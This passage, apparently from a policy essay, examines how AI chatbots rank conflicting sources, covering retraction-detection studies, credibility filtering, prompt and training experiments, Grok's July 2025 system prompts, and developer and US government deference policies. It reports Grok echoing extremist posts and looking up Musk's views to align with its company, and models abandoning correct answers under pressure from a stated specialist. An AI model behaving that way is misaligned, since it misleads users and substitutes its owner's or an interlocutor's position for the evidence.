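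The three models seldom made the opposite mistake, giving 28 false alarms in nearly 49,000 answers about ordinary papers, or 0.06%. They correctly answered "yes" for about 15% of the retracted papers. A "yes" multiplies the odds of a retraction by more than 200, but a "no" lowers them by only about 15%. These figures are rough, because the retracted papers were famous and the others mostly weren't. The models' reasons were also unreliable. Gemma correctly said that *Nature* had retracted a paper claiming near-ambient superconductivity, but gave fabricated data as the reason. According to the official notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

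Chatbots are more likely to wrongly flag a paper as retracted when its author has a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots by Konradin Metze and colleagues. Their reference list included retracted and intact papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and papers by other people named J. Boldt. The chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. His record is a good reason to read his remaining papers carefully, but it doesn't establish whether a journal has retracted a particular one.

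Models also fail to mention retractions and other reliability concerns without being prompted. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns, and 190 of the papers received relatively high scores.

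Products with search do better but still make many mistakes. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools in the summer of 2025 on 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited retracted papers on record. Each tool answered five questions about each paper, ranging from a general overview of the topic to the reason for the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools marketed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't answer all five correctly for any paper. Newer versions may have improved, but even a strong model would do better to look up a paper's status in a retraction database than to infer it.

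### Consensus and dissent

A model can also weigh a claim by how many scientists support it. Their agreement is weaker evidence when they share data or a method, even if each worked carefully.

The effect of partly shared error is easy to calculate. If *n* studies are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent studies. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 studies are worth about 4.2 independent ones, and no number of further studies with the same shared error can bring the total above 5. Twenty studies that all rely on people remembering what they ate, for example, would share whatever errors people tend to make about their diets.

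Counting articles is even less reliable than counting studies. Wan and colleagues illustrate the aspartame dispute with one article that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". Both discuss the same French study of about 100,000 adults, which found a 13% higher cancer risk among heavy users of artificial sweeteners. The study was observational, so the heavy users may have differed from other people in ways that affect cancer risk. A model that counted the two articles as separate evidence would miss that they disagree about how to interpret one result.

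The official bodies in the aspartame dispute answered different questions. The WHO's cancer research agency listed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic", which is a judgment about whether it could cause cancer at all. Food regulators authorise it because they consider normal amounts safe. Trade groups attacked the agency's review. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they're wrong.

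A minority view deserves more weight than its share of supporters when it rests on evidence the majority lacks. In the example with a correlation of 0.2, another study with the same shared error would add only 0.03 to the total of 4.2, while an equally precise study free of that error would add 1, or 30 times as much. If that study disagreed with the other 20, a model should report it prominently. A dissenter who rereads the old data and repeats an objection that others have answered adds little, and the claim that vaccines cause autism is closer to this kind of dissent.

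The same caution applies to agreement between models. The three models in Thelwall's test all missed the same 125 of 161 retractions. If they had made their mistakes independently, that number would have been about 98. GPT-OSS failed to recognise 132 retractions, and the other two models caught only seven of those between them. Jinadu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the same paper more than 60% of the time in each pairing, compared with about 10% for random choices. Some of that agreement must reflect papers that did answer the question best. But when a user checks one chatbot's answer against another's, the second answer may add little independent evidence.

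## Changing the ranking: prompts, source filters and training

Before a chatbot answers a question, search software usually picks some documents, the product labels them with their sources, and the operator instructs the model how to use them. The model's response then depends on its training. A developer can change the ranking of sources at any of these stages. An operator who builds on someone else's model usually controls only the documents, labels and instructions.

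### A fixed list of official sources

The strictest control over documents is a list of permitted sources. The US government adopted one for America.gov, a chatbot that the White House launched on 29 September 2026. The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources", according to *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder). *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) puts the number of sources at more than 29,000 and names Google as a technology partner. For now the site only provides information on matters such as benefits, fees and deadlines, but the president has signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it, according to *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026).

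Such a list works well for a question about a passport fee. The State Department sets the fee, so it is the authority on the amount, and the list keeps forum posts and forged notices out of the model's input. But the list also excludes anyone who could correct the government when it is wrong.

Even with the list, the chatbot contradicted the president. On the morning of the launch, it used official price data to answer that grocery prices had not fallen sharply, according to Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*. The president had claimed that they had come way down since his predecessor, Joe Biden, was in office. The chatbot also contradicted his claims that the country requires 72 vaccine shots for children and that Americans pay the world's lowest prices for prescription drugs. Government sources include statistics and reports that civil servants compiled under several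 administrations, and many of them conflict with what a president says, so a rule to use only official sources doesn't settle which official source to follow.

Within hours the chatbot's answers became less predictable. Legum reports that it refused the grocery question that afternoon and was answering such questions again by the evening. On launch day, it also told users that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 election. A day later it said in reply to the same question that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still rejected the president's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. Also on 30 September, some users got answers about the election and the attack on the Capitol while others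 got refusals, according to Lotz's *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026).

Legum calls the refusals censorship, but the cause is unclear. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The mixed results could come from a new instruction, a filter on political questions, an update that had reached only some users, or random variation between answers. A change to the source list seems less likely, because the chatbot still used official statistics to contradict the president about inflation. The government's records of the 2020 election were the same on both days, so users can't tell from a published source list when a product will withhold what those sources contain.

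Health is a harder test, because Kennedy, the health secretary, runs the agencies that the chatbot cites. Gounder, a doctor, asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some right and others wrong. Where Kennedy's department is a party to the dispute, a chatbot limited to government sources may only repeat the department's opinion, though he said on launch day that AI could give patients a second opinion better informed than any doctor's. The chatbot's source list excludes the American Academy of Pediatrics, although Brown found that many paediatricians no longer send families to the CDC for vaccine advice. Limiting sources to the government also can't resolve the conflict between the CDC schedule in force and the president's August order, since both are official.

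### Filtering and re-ranking by credibility

A search system can instead admit any source and favour the more reliable ones. Ge, Wu and colleagues tested ways of doing this in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, searched Google for each, and kept the 611 for which GPT-4 found pages on both sides. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. An Iranian news agency reported this as true, while the BBC reported Pogba's denial.

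A model received the five most relevant passages for each claim and answered yes or no. The researchers took their ratings of outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses outlets' accuracy and political leaning. In one version of the system, they removed pages from low-rated outlets before choosing the passages. In another, they kept every page but changed the score that determined which passages the model received:

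ranking score = relevance + β × credibility

The number β sets how much credibility counts. Suppose a blog post has a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2, and a page from a respected newspaper has a relevance of 0.6 and a credibility of 0.9. With β at 0.5, the blog post scores 1.0 and the newspaper page 1.05, so the newspaper comes first. That is the intended result if both pages address the claim. But if the newspaper page is less relevant because it barely mentions Pogba, the system has ranked a credible page about something else above the evidence.

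In a third version, the researchers left the choice of passages alone and added a description of each outlet to the prompt, covering its accuracy and bias. These are the accuracies when the models answered directly:

| Use of the outlet ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Remove low-rated outlets | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Add credibility to the ranking score | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
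| Describe each outlet in the prompt | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Removing outlets made almost no difference, and changing the ranking score made all three models worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible page is not always relevant, and that a single score discards most of what a description contains. They also warn that a filter can remove the misleading page a model needs in order to recognise the false claim.

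The filter may also have had too little information about the sources. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable, so a filter that followed its ratings perfectly would have missed most of them. People who rated the sources for the study did no better, and judged 69.8% of the flagged ones trustworthy. When the researchers used a language model to describe outlets that the website did not cover, the filter apparently removed more pages that it should have kept. Llama's accuracy fell from 71.4% without a filter to 67.1% with this version.

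A system can also estimate reliability without anyone's ratings. Hwang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* by checking sources against one another across many questions, then giving the more reliable ones more weight in a vote. This is the weighted vote described earlier, with estimated accuracies in place of known ones. But websites that republish the same material will often agree, so a system that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy may rate them all highly.

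### Telling the model about its sources

Descriptions in the prompt worked best in Ge and colleagues' tests, but the gains were small. They report improvements of 10 points for Llama and 5 for Mistral. When the models answered directly, however, the gains on the same measures were at most 3.2 and 2.5 points, even with the extra descriptions the language model had written.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here. Of the 611 claims, 486 were false, so a program that always answered "no" would score 79.5%, higher than all but one of the figures in the table. The researchers therefore also report macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight and on which the same program would score about 44%. Mistral scored 70.8% without descriptions and 73.1% with them, so it was distinguishing true claims from false ones, and the descriptions helped slightly.

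Descriptions make the input longer, which may be why they helped Qwen2 least. They also have to be correct. In a small test, four researchers judged 20 claims between them. Their accuracy was 49.5% without descriptions, 50.3% with descriptions based on the website's ratings, and 48.5% when a model had written some of the descriptions. Ge and colleagues conclude that generated descriptions can mislead people, but with so few claims these differences could easily be chance.

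An operator can also hide the sources' names, which eliminated most of the political skew in the earlier tests on news articles. But a model reading about Pogba would then have two confident, contradictory reports and no way to tell which came from the BBC. Replacing each name with a relevant credential, such as an outlet's record of corrections, would keep some of that information. Khan and colleagues suggest using credentials to steer models' choices among unfamiliar sources, though in their tests models used follower counts and founding dates inconsistently.

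### Why "choose the cheapest" works better than "don't be biased"

Instructions are the easiest way to change the ranking, but their effect depends heavily on what they ask for. When Khan and colleagues told models choosing between news articles not to favour any outlet, the models' preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets hardly changed, and sometimes grew. The researchers also had models choose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. When told to focus on delivery time, it picked the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%.

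Khan and colleagues explain that the news instruction requires a model to ignore a preference it already has, while the shopping instructions steer it towards a new one. The shopping instructions are also much easier to carry out. A model can follow "choose the cheapest" by comparing prices in the prompt, but to follow "do not favour any outlet" it would have to estimate how much the outlet's name affected its judgment and correct for that. Researchers can measure this effect by comparing answers with and without source labels, but a model that answers once, with the names visible, has no unlabelled answer to compare with.

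The comparison also favours the shopping instructions because most Amazon sellers are little known, so the models had few learned preferences among them to overcome. A fairer test would use famous news outlets and ask for something concrete, such as the article that quotes the most named witnesses. If models followed that instruction regardless of the outlet, the difference would be mostly due to wording, and if they still favoured certain outlets, it would be mostly due to learned preferences.

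Models often depart from even a concrete instruction. When told to focus on price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose a seller other than the cheapest 30% of the time, and when told to focus on delivery, it gave less weight to price. A shopper could use an instruction to get a better deal, but a platform could also use one to promote its own products. Khan and colleagues note that Amazon's own algorithm for choosing a default seller strongly favours products that Amazon sells or ships, whereas the models gave more weight to price and ratings.

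Ge and colleagues' results also suggest that vague instructions have little effect. Telling models to identify and disregard misleading passages, without giving them information about the outlets, raised accuracy by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen2, but lowered it by 1.5 for Mistral.

### Checking the evidence before changing an answer

An instruction can also give a model a procedure to follow when someone disagrees with it. Tang and Lin added one to the prompts in which a specialist assistant contradicted the model's first answer. It told the model to check whether the excerpt supported a change, to revise only if it did, and to rely on the excerpt if the specialist offered no new evidence. These are the numbers of answers that changed in each direction on a subset of their questions:

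| Model | Right answers lost, without the check | Right answers lost, with the check | Errors corrected, without the check | Errors corrected, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 80 | 41 | 13 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38 | 16 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 171 | 76 | 39 | 45 |

The check prevented more than half of the losses without reducing the number of corrections. A model that had become less likely to change any answer would have made fewer corrections too, so the instruction seems to have made these models more selective. But they still lost 76 right answers and corrected only 45 errors, so they would have done better to ignore the specialist. The prompts with and without the check also contained different amounts of filler text, so the instruction may not account for the whole improvement.

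The check helped much less when the specialist gave reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 went along with a wrong argument 24.7% of the time without the check and 20.2% with it. That is a reduction of about 18%, compared with 64% when the specialist gave only an answer. GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 28.1% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the four newer models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, showed no clear improvement.

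A likely reason is that the arguments came from the same excerpt as the question. GPT-4o mini had written them to support a given answer, so a wrong argument could rest on a misreading of a real sentence. A model that checks whether the excerpt supports a change would then find apparent support. To reject the argument, it has to find the flaw, and an instruction to check the evidence doesn't make it better at that.

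The check also depends on the excerpt containing everything relevant. If a cardiologist who has examined the patient disagrees with a chatbot, an instruction to trust the documents over the person could lead the chatbot to discard the better evidence. A clinical version would have to tell the chatbot to ask what the cardiologist found. Tang and Lin leave open how the check performs when the other side brings new evidence.

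Some reversals come from randomness in how a model picks its answer, not from the source. Tang and Lin ran the models with a setting that adds this randomness. In 63% of the cases where Llama 3.1 8B switched to the specialist's answer, its scores for "yes" and "no" still favoured its first answer. The disagreement had made the specialist's answer more likely, and the model then picked it by chance. For Mistral 7B the figure was 27%. An operator can easily turn this randomness off, but that doesn't remove the effect of titles. In a test without randomness, GPT-4o mini still reversed 6.4% of its answers for a specialist and 3.6% for an anonymous assistant.

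### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Operators rarely publish their instructions, so outsiders can seldom link a change in wording to a change in behaviour. Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X, is a partial exception. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

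In early July, xAI added an instruction for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It also added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The instruction about the media lowers the rank of one group of sources without naming a better one. Grok can search users' posts on X, so following the instruction there may lead it to give those posts more weight.

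On 8 July Grok published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness, but on 12 July it instead blamed a software update that had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said the instructions led Grok to echo users' extremist posts, and deleted the old code. Although the instructions did not rank sources, telling Grok to match a post's tone evidently gave that post great influence over the content of the reply.

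When users asked Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, for its own view of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk. On 15 July, xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and so had looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

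If that explanation is right, Grok treated a question about who is right in a war as a question about xAI's position. Musk is an authority on the company's position because he runs it, but not on the war. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This resembles the instruction not to favour any news outlet, which did little in Khan and colleagues' test, but part of it is easier to enforce, because anyone who can see the model's searches can check whether it still looks up Musk's posts. It is much harder to check whether its answers favour his views when it hasn't searched for them.

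### Training a model to weigh sources

Training can change behavior that instructions don't, but it requires access to the model's weights. For example, training reduced the effect of repeated text more than a prompt did. Adding an average "authority" signal inside a model is quicker than training, but it had almost no effect.

One approach is to teach a model to use credibility labels. Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, labeled documents as having high, medium or low credibility and trained open-weight models on answers that explained how they had used the labels. Training teaches the model how to weigh sources, while the labels specify which ones to trust, so an operator can change an agency's label when its standing changes without retraining the model. But the method depends on whoever assigns the labels to get them right. The trained model will follow a wrong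 label as readily as a right one, and Ge and colleagues' results show how incomplete such ratings can be.

Another approach is to train models on the outcome of disagreements. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had models argue with each other and built training examples from the arguments. A model was rewarded for keeping its answer when the other side was wrong and for changing it when the other side was right. Models trained on both kinds of example did best overall, because those trained only to resist also rejected good corrections. Compared with a credibility label, this training more directly addresses the fault that Tang and Lin measured, because the reward depends on whether the change was right and not on who asked for it.

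This kind of training requires questions with known answers, however. A developer can reward a model for resisting a false claim about trivia, but there is no agreed answer to when a woman of average risk should start having mammograms. A model trained on trivia might also resist false claims about medicine, or it might learn only that confident disagreement about trivia is often wrong.

The right balance between resistance and acceptance also depends on how reliable the documents are. The training on mixed claims described earlier made Qwen3 8B 49 points better at keeping a right answer and 27 points worse at accepting a correction. Suppose a model is right a share *a* of the time, and its documents are wrong a share *w* of the time, independently of the model's own errors. If the training has the same effects, it raises accuracy when

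a × w × 0.49 > (1 − a) × (1 − w) × 0.27

| Model's accuracy without documents | Share of wrong documents above which the training helps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 95% | 3% |

For a model that is right 80% of the time, this training would improve answers drawn from an open web search where one document in five is wrong, but worsen answers drawn from a hospital library where one in fifty is wrong. A more accurate model gains from scepticism at a lower rate of document errors, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer errors for the documents to correct.

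A developer that sells one model to both customers has to choose a single balance or train the model to adjust to what it is told about its documents. Retraining a model also takes much longer than changing a source list or a prompt. A developer that had taught its model in early 2025 to trust the CDC on vaccines would have had to retrain it after the agency rewrote its autism page that November, or rely on instructions to override what it had learned.

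## What a deference policy should say

Before changing how a model ranks sources, a developer has to decide which ranking it wants. A deference policy records that decision by setting out which sources the model should follow, when it should depart from them, and what it should tell the user when they disagree. Several developers have published rules that bear on this, and the US government has written rules for the models it buys. Most of these rules are clearer about plain falsehoods than about contradictions between credible bodies.

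### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI trains its models to follow its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants them to behave. In the October 2025 version, a section on objectivity tells models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When a topic has several perspectives, models should divide their attention according to each one's "level of acceptance and evidential support". The section doesn't define "reliable sources" or rank any agencies, courts or journals.

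Acceptance and evidence can also conflict, and the section doesn't settle which should count for more. In 2020, for instance, a model that relied on acceptance would have presented graded exercise as standard treatment for chronic fatigue syndrome, while one that relied on the evidence might have warned that the trials used broader definitions of the illness.

One of the spec's examples contains a conflict between sources, though OpenAI doesn't present it as one. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves the answer 6,972,807, a January 2025 figure from the statistics site Worldometer, which uses United Nations data. It rejects 6,109,644, the figure from Paraguay's 2022 census, as probably out of date. But for growth to explain the 14% difference, the population would have had to grow by about 6% a year, several times its usual rate, so the census and the UN-based estimate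 evidently disagree. A better answer would give both figures and explain that the census is a count, which may have missed people, and Worldometer's figure is an estimate.

OpenAI describes the chain of command, which decides between conflicting instructions, as the core of its Model Spec. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Retrieved documents and quoted text come last, with no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. This is practical authority, the kind a judge has over a witness. Instructions on a web page therefore don't bind the model, but the chain of command doesn't settle how far the model should believe the page, since it ranks a CDC report and an anonymous post equally.

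The objectivity rule is only a default, which developers and users can override. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and in the approved answer the model argues that side without mentioning the instruction. In another, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles. In the approved answer, the model gives the distance in kilometres and explains that it can't use miles.

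A hospital that tells its chatbot to follow the Preventive Services Task Force on screening falls somewhere between these examples. The first suggests that the chatbot can follow the instruction silently, and the second that it should tell the user about it. OpenAI generally forbids a model to apply an instruction silently if that would mislead the user, but it makes an exception for instructions marked as confidential, so a hospital could keep its choice of authority secret. OpenAI is stricter in ChatGPT itself, where it doesn't let outside customisation introduce biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

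The spec also has a test for when a model should mention uncertainty, which is whether doing so would or should affect what the user does. If the same test were applied to disagreements between sources, a model would raise the mammogram dispute with a woman deciding whether to book a scan, but not with a student asking how the machine works.

OpenAI updated the spec on 18 August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. That should help with questions that assume a link between vaccines and autism. The company's summary of the update doesn't mention conflicts between credible sources.

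### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to hold calibrated beliefs based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when these are in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true.

An official position can't simply override the evidence. That principle leaves open how strong the contrary evidence has to be, and what to do when two official bodies disagree. Claude also can't ignore agencies, because a competent agency's considered view is itself evidence. A calibrated model that disagrees with one should usually become less confident in its own view.

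Google's guidelines for its Gemini app treat medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus as a harmful inaccuracy. That rule works for vaccines and autism, but it doesn't help with mammograms at 45, on which there is no consensus. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models restricts what people may do with them and doesn't cover which sources a model should believe. xAI's closest equivalent to a deference policy is Grok's published system prompts, including the July 2025 instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

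### What US agencies have to ask for

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to carry it out. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending.

The order's first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

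The wording on contradictory information comes close to a rule for conflicting authorities, and it favours reporting the conflict. But the result depends on which information counts as reliable, and neither principle defines that. If the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism counts as reliable, a model must treat the question as uncertain; otherwise it can say plainly that the evidence shows no link.

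Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. A vendor can supply all of these without explaining how its model ranks sources. Vought lets each agency decide whether it needs more detail. Those that do may also ask for the system prompts that govern how the model responds when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation".

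Each agency also judges whether its vendors comply, and can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The health department could therefore judge whether a model is truthful about the department's own dispute with paediatricians. The memo doesn't require models to agree with the agency that buys them, but a vendor may not want to risk a large contract by letting its model disagree.

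The requirements have applied to every solicitation for a language model since 11 December 2025, and they lapse after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise. They don't cover national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them there where practicable. In a May letter, the Department of Energy (2026) said agencies must enforce the principles when they buy language models. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October and called compliance mandatory, but let its branches adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

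The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has written a separate clause on AI. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause took effect on 19 October and is mainly about protecting government data. A formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

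### Following the official body or the evidence

A developer that wants a more definite policy could tell its model to follow the competent official body. Anyone could then predict the model's answer and check it. The body usually has staff, data and legal responsibilities that a chatbot lacks. It is also often more likely to be right on questions of fact than even a model that reads the evidence well.

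Suppose an agency and a model give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent and neither answer was likelier beforehand, the earlier method for combining sources gives these results:

| How often the agency is right | How often the model's own reading is right | Chance that the agency is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 77% |
| 95% | 98% | 28% |
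| 70% | 85% | 29% |

A model that reads the evidence correctly 85% of the time should still defer to an agency that is right 95% of the time. If the model learned some of its mistakes from the agency's publications, their errors overlap, which strengthens the case for deferring.

Political capture is the main danger in deferring to an agency. When appointees overrule the agency's scientists, its accuracy on that subject might fall from 95% to 70%, and a model that relies on the agency's name would keep deferring when it should have stopped. The policy can guard against this by basing deference on the process that earned the agency its reputation. The model follows a statement if the agency's own experts reviewed it and the agency published its evidence, but gives the statement less weight if officials bypassed that review.

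A developer that decides an agency has bypassed its review may be mistaken or under political pressure itself. It should therefore publish its reasons with a date, and limit the exception to the subject where the process failed.

Following the weight of the evidence would avoid much of this trouble. It is the policy closest to Anthropic's rule, and scientific agencies are supposed to follow it themselves. But a model may be overconfident in its own reading of the evidence. If it is right 85% of the time but believes it is right 98% of the time, it will act on the second row of the table when the first row applies. It will then side with itself in every such disagreement and be wrong in 77% of them.

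This worry is realistic, since GPT-5 made confident errors about overruled cases. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't assume their confidence is accurate on untested questions.

The best safeguard is to require that, before a model contradicts an official body on public health, it be able to name a qualified body or a published review that has independently reached the same conclusion. The paediatricians' academy would meet that condition on vaccines and autism. Under this rule, the model could never be the first to point out an official mistake. That seems acceptable for a public chatbot, but a research tool for specialists could have a looser rule, as long as the tool presents its conclusion as its own.

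### Reporting the disagreement or letting users choose

Many disputes have no correct side. When a woman asks about mammograms, for example, the model can report both medical bodies' positions and explain why they differ, so that she can weigh the trade-off herself.

The same approach works badly when one side is wrong. If a chatbot cites the CDC and the academy side by side on autism, a parent may reasonably conclude that experts are evenly divided. To avoid this false balance, the chatbot should explain the grounds of the dispute and give a verdict where the evidence supports one. OpenAI's spec also warns against false neutrality.

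Reporting a disagreement can also bury urgent advice. In the emergency contraception example, the model should first tell the woman to act at once. It can explain the difference between the packaging and the WHO's guidance in the next sentence.

Users and operators sometimes have good reasons to choose the authorities themselves. A midwife has to follow her clinic's guideline. A Catholic and a Muslim who ask whether a contract is permissible may each want a ruling from their own tradition. A model's developer has no special competence to make these choices for them.

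But people may also choose sources that agree with them. A parent who distrusts vaccines could choose three organisations that do too, and the chatbot would repeat their claims in fluent, confident prose. A policy can reduce this risk by letting users choose whose views the model reports, while keeping the model's own factual claims the same for everyone. The model could tell the parent what the three organisations believe and then explain that the studies contradict them. This fits OpenAI's rule that the facts in an answer should not depend on the user's opinion. A determined parent could still switch to a product that agrees with them.

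Operators need a further limit because their users usually can't see which authority the operator has chosen. A hospital should be free to choose among qualified bodies, but its chatbot should name the one it follows, and no confidentiality setting should prevent this. A user who knows that the answer comes from the Task Force can look for a second opinion.

### One ranking for a billion people

A ranking that would be reasonable for one doctor is riskier when a single model applies it to a billion people. If three independent advisers are each right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a person who follows the majority will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. Asking an equally accurate model three times will usually still leave them wrong about 5% of the time, because the model repeats its mistakes.

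Uniform advice also removes evidence, because researchers can't compare how patients fare under different guidelines if every clinic follows the one that the same model recommends. And when a model's ranking of authorities has so much influence, governments, companies and campaigners all have a motive to press the developer to change it.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) accepts that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed parts of it in response to their disagreements. Surveys are a sensible way to learn how people want a model to present a dispute, but they can't establish which health agency is right. The revised Model Spec is also still one set of defaults for everyone.

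A developer can keep a ranking and still lower the risk by making the default depend on where the user lives, showing serious disagreements in the answer, and publishing the ranking so that outsiders can criticise it. If the developer changes the ranking, it should also publish the old version and the reason for the change.

### Goldman's tests

All of these policies need a way to judge which bodies deserve trust. The five kinds of evidence in Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper on experts can serve as tests, though each applies somewhat differently to a model than to a layperson.

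The first test is to compare the arguments. Goldman separates esoteric claims, which only specialists can check, from exoteric ones, which a layperson can check too. Even when the claims are esoteric, a layperson can notice that one expert answers the other's objections and gets no answer in return. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence of expertise, but warns that quick and polished replies may only reflect skill at debating. Even a model that can evaluate the technical claims should check whether each authority has answered the strongest objection to its position, because an unanswered objection is easier to spot than a subtle error in the evidence.

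The second test is to count the experts on each side. Goldman is cautious about this because of cases like the guru's followers. *When Experts Disagree* (2006), by the philosopher David Coady, disputes Goldman's view and gives a qualified defence of counting. Coady argues, among other things, that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow, even if they can't judge the claim itself.

The paediatricians who stopped relying on the CDC for vaccine advice illustrate Coady's point, because they did so when the agency's process changed. A website that automatically copies every press release has made no such choice. A model should therefore give some weight to a follower's agreement if the follower would have stopped following the source had it become unreliable, though less than it would give an independent review.

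The third test uses credentials and the opinions of other experts. A policy needs to do little to promote this test, because a title alone often changes a model's answer. It should treat credentials as a reason to consult a source, and rely on the other tests once the source's evidence is available.

The fourth test is a source's interests and biases. A model with search can often find out who funds a society or who appointed a panel, which many laypeople would never check. For example, the two radiology societies that criticised the College's mammogram guidance have members who are paid to read mammograms, but their estimate of additional deaths could still be right.

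Goldman thinks that the fifth test, an expert's track record, may be the most useful. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculations for an eclipse but can see whether it happens on the predicted day. After enough correct predictions, it is reasonable to trust the astronomer about things the layperson can't observe. A model can similarly judge a health agency by comparing the agency's past forecasts with what happened, or by finding out how often it later reversed its advice, though an agency that never corrects itself isn't necessarily more accurate.

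### Clauses for medicine, law and science

The three clauses below are proposals, not quotations from any developer's policy. They are for a general chatbot that can search the web. The medical clause starts from an official body and allows limited departures:

> On a medical question, start from the current guideline of the body responsible for the subject where the user lives, and check that it is in force. Depart from it on a matter of fact if strong published evidence contradicts it and another qualified body or independent review has reached the same conclusion as that evidence. Give it less weight if the issuing body bypassed its normal scientific review. If qualified bodies weigh the same benefits and harms differently, give each recommendation and explain the difference. Tell the user whose guidance the answer follows, when that guidance was issued, and about any disagreement that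 could change what they do. Keep medical advice separate from what an insurer, school or regulator requires.

The requirement for outside support protects against an overconfident model, and the sentence on scientific review protects against a captured agency. The clause will sometimes delay corrections. If an agency makes an honest mistake that no other body has noticed, the model will repeat it, though it can still mention the contrary evidence.

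In law, a model has no comparable freedom to depart from the governing source:

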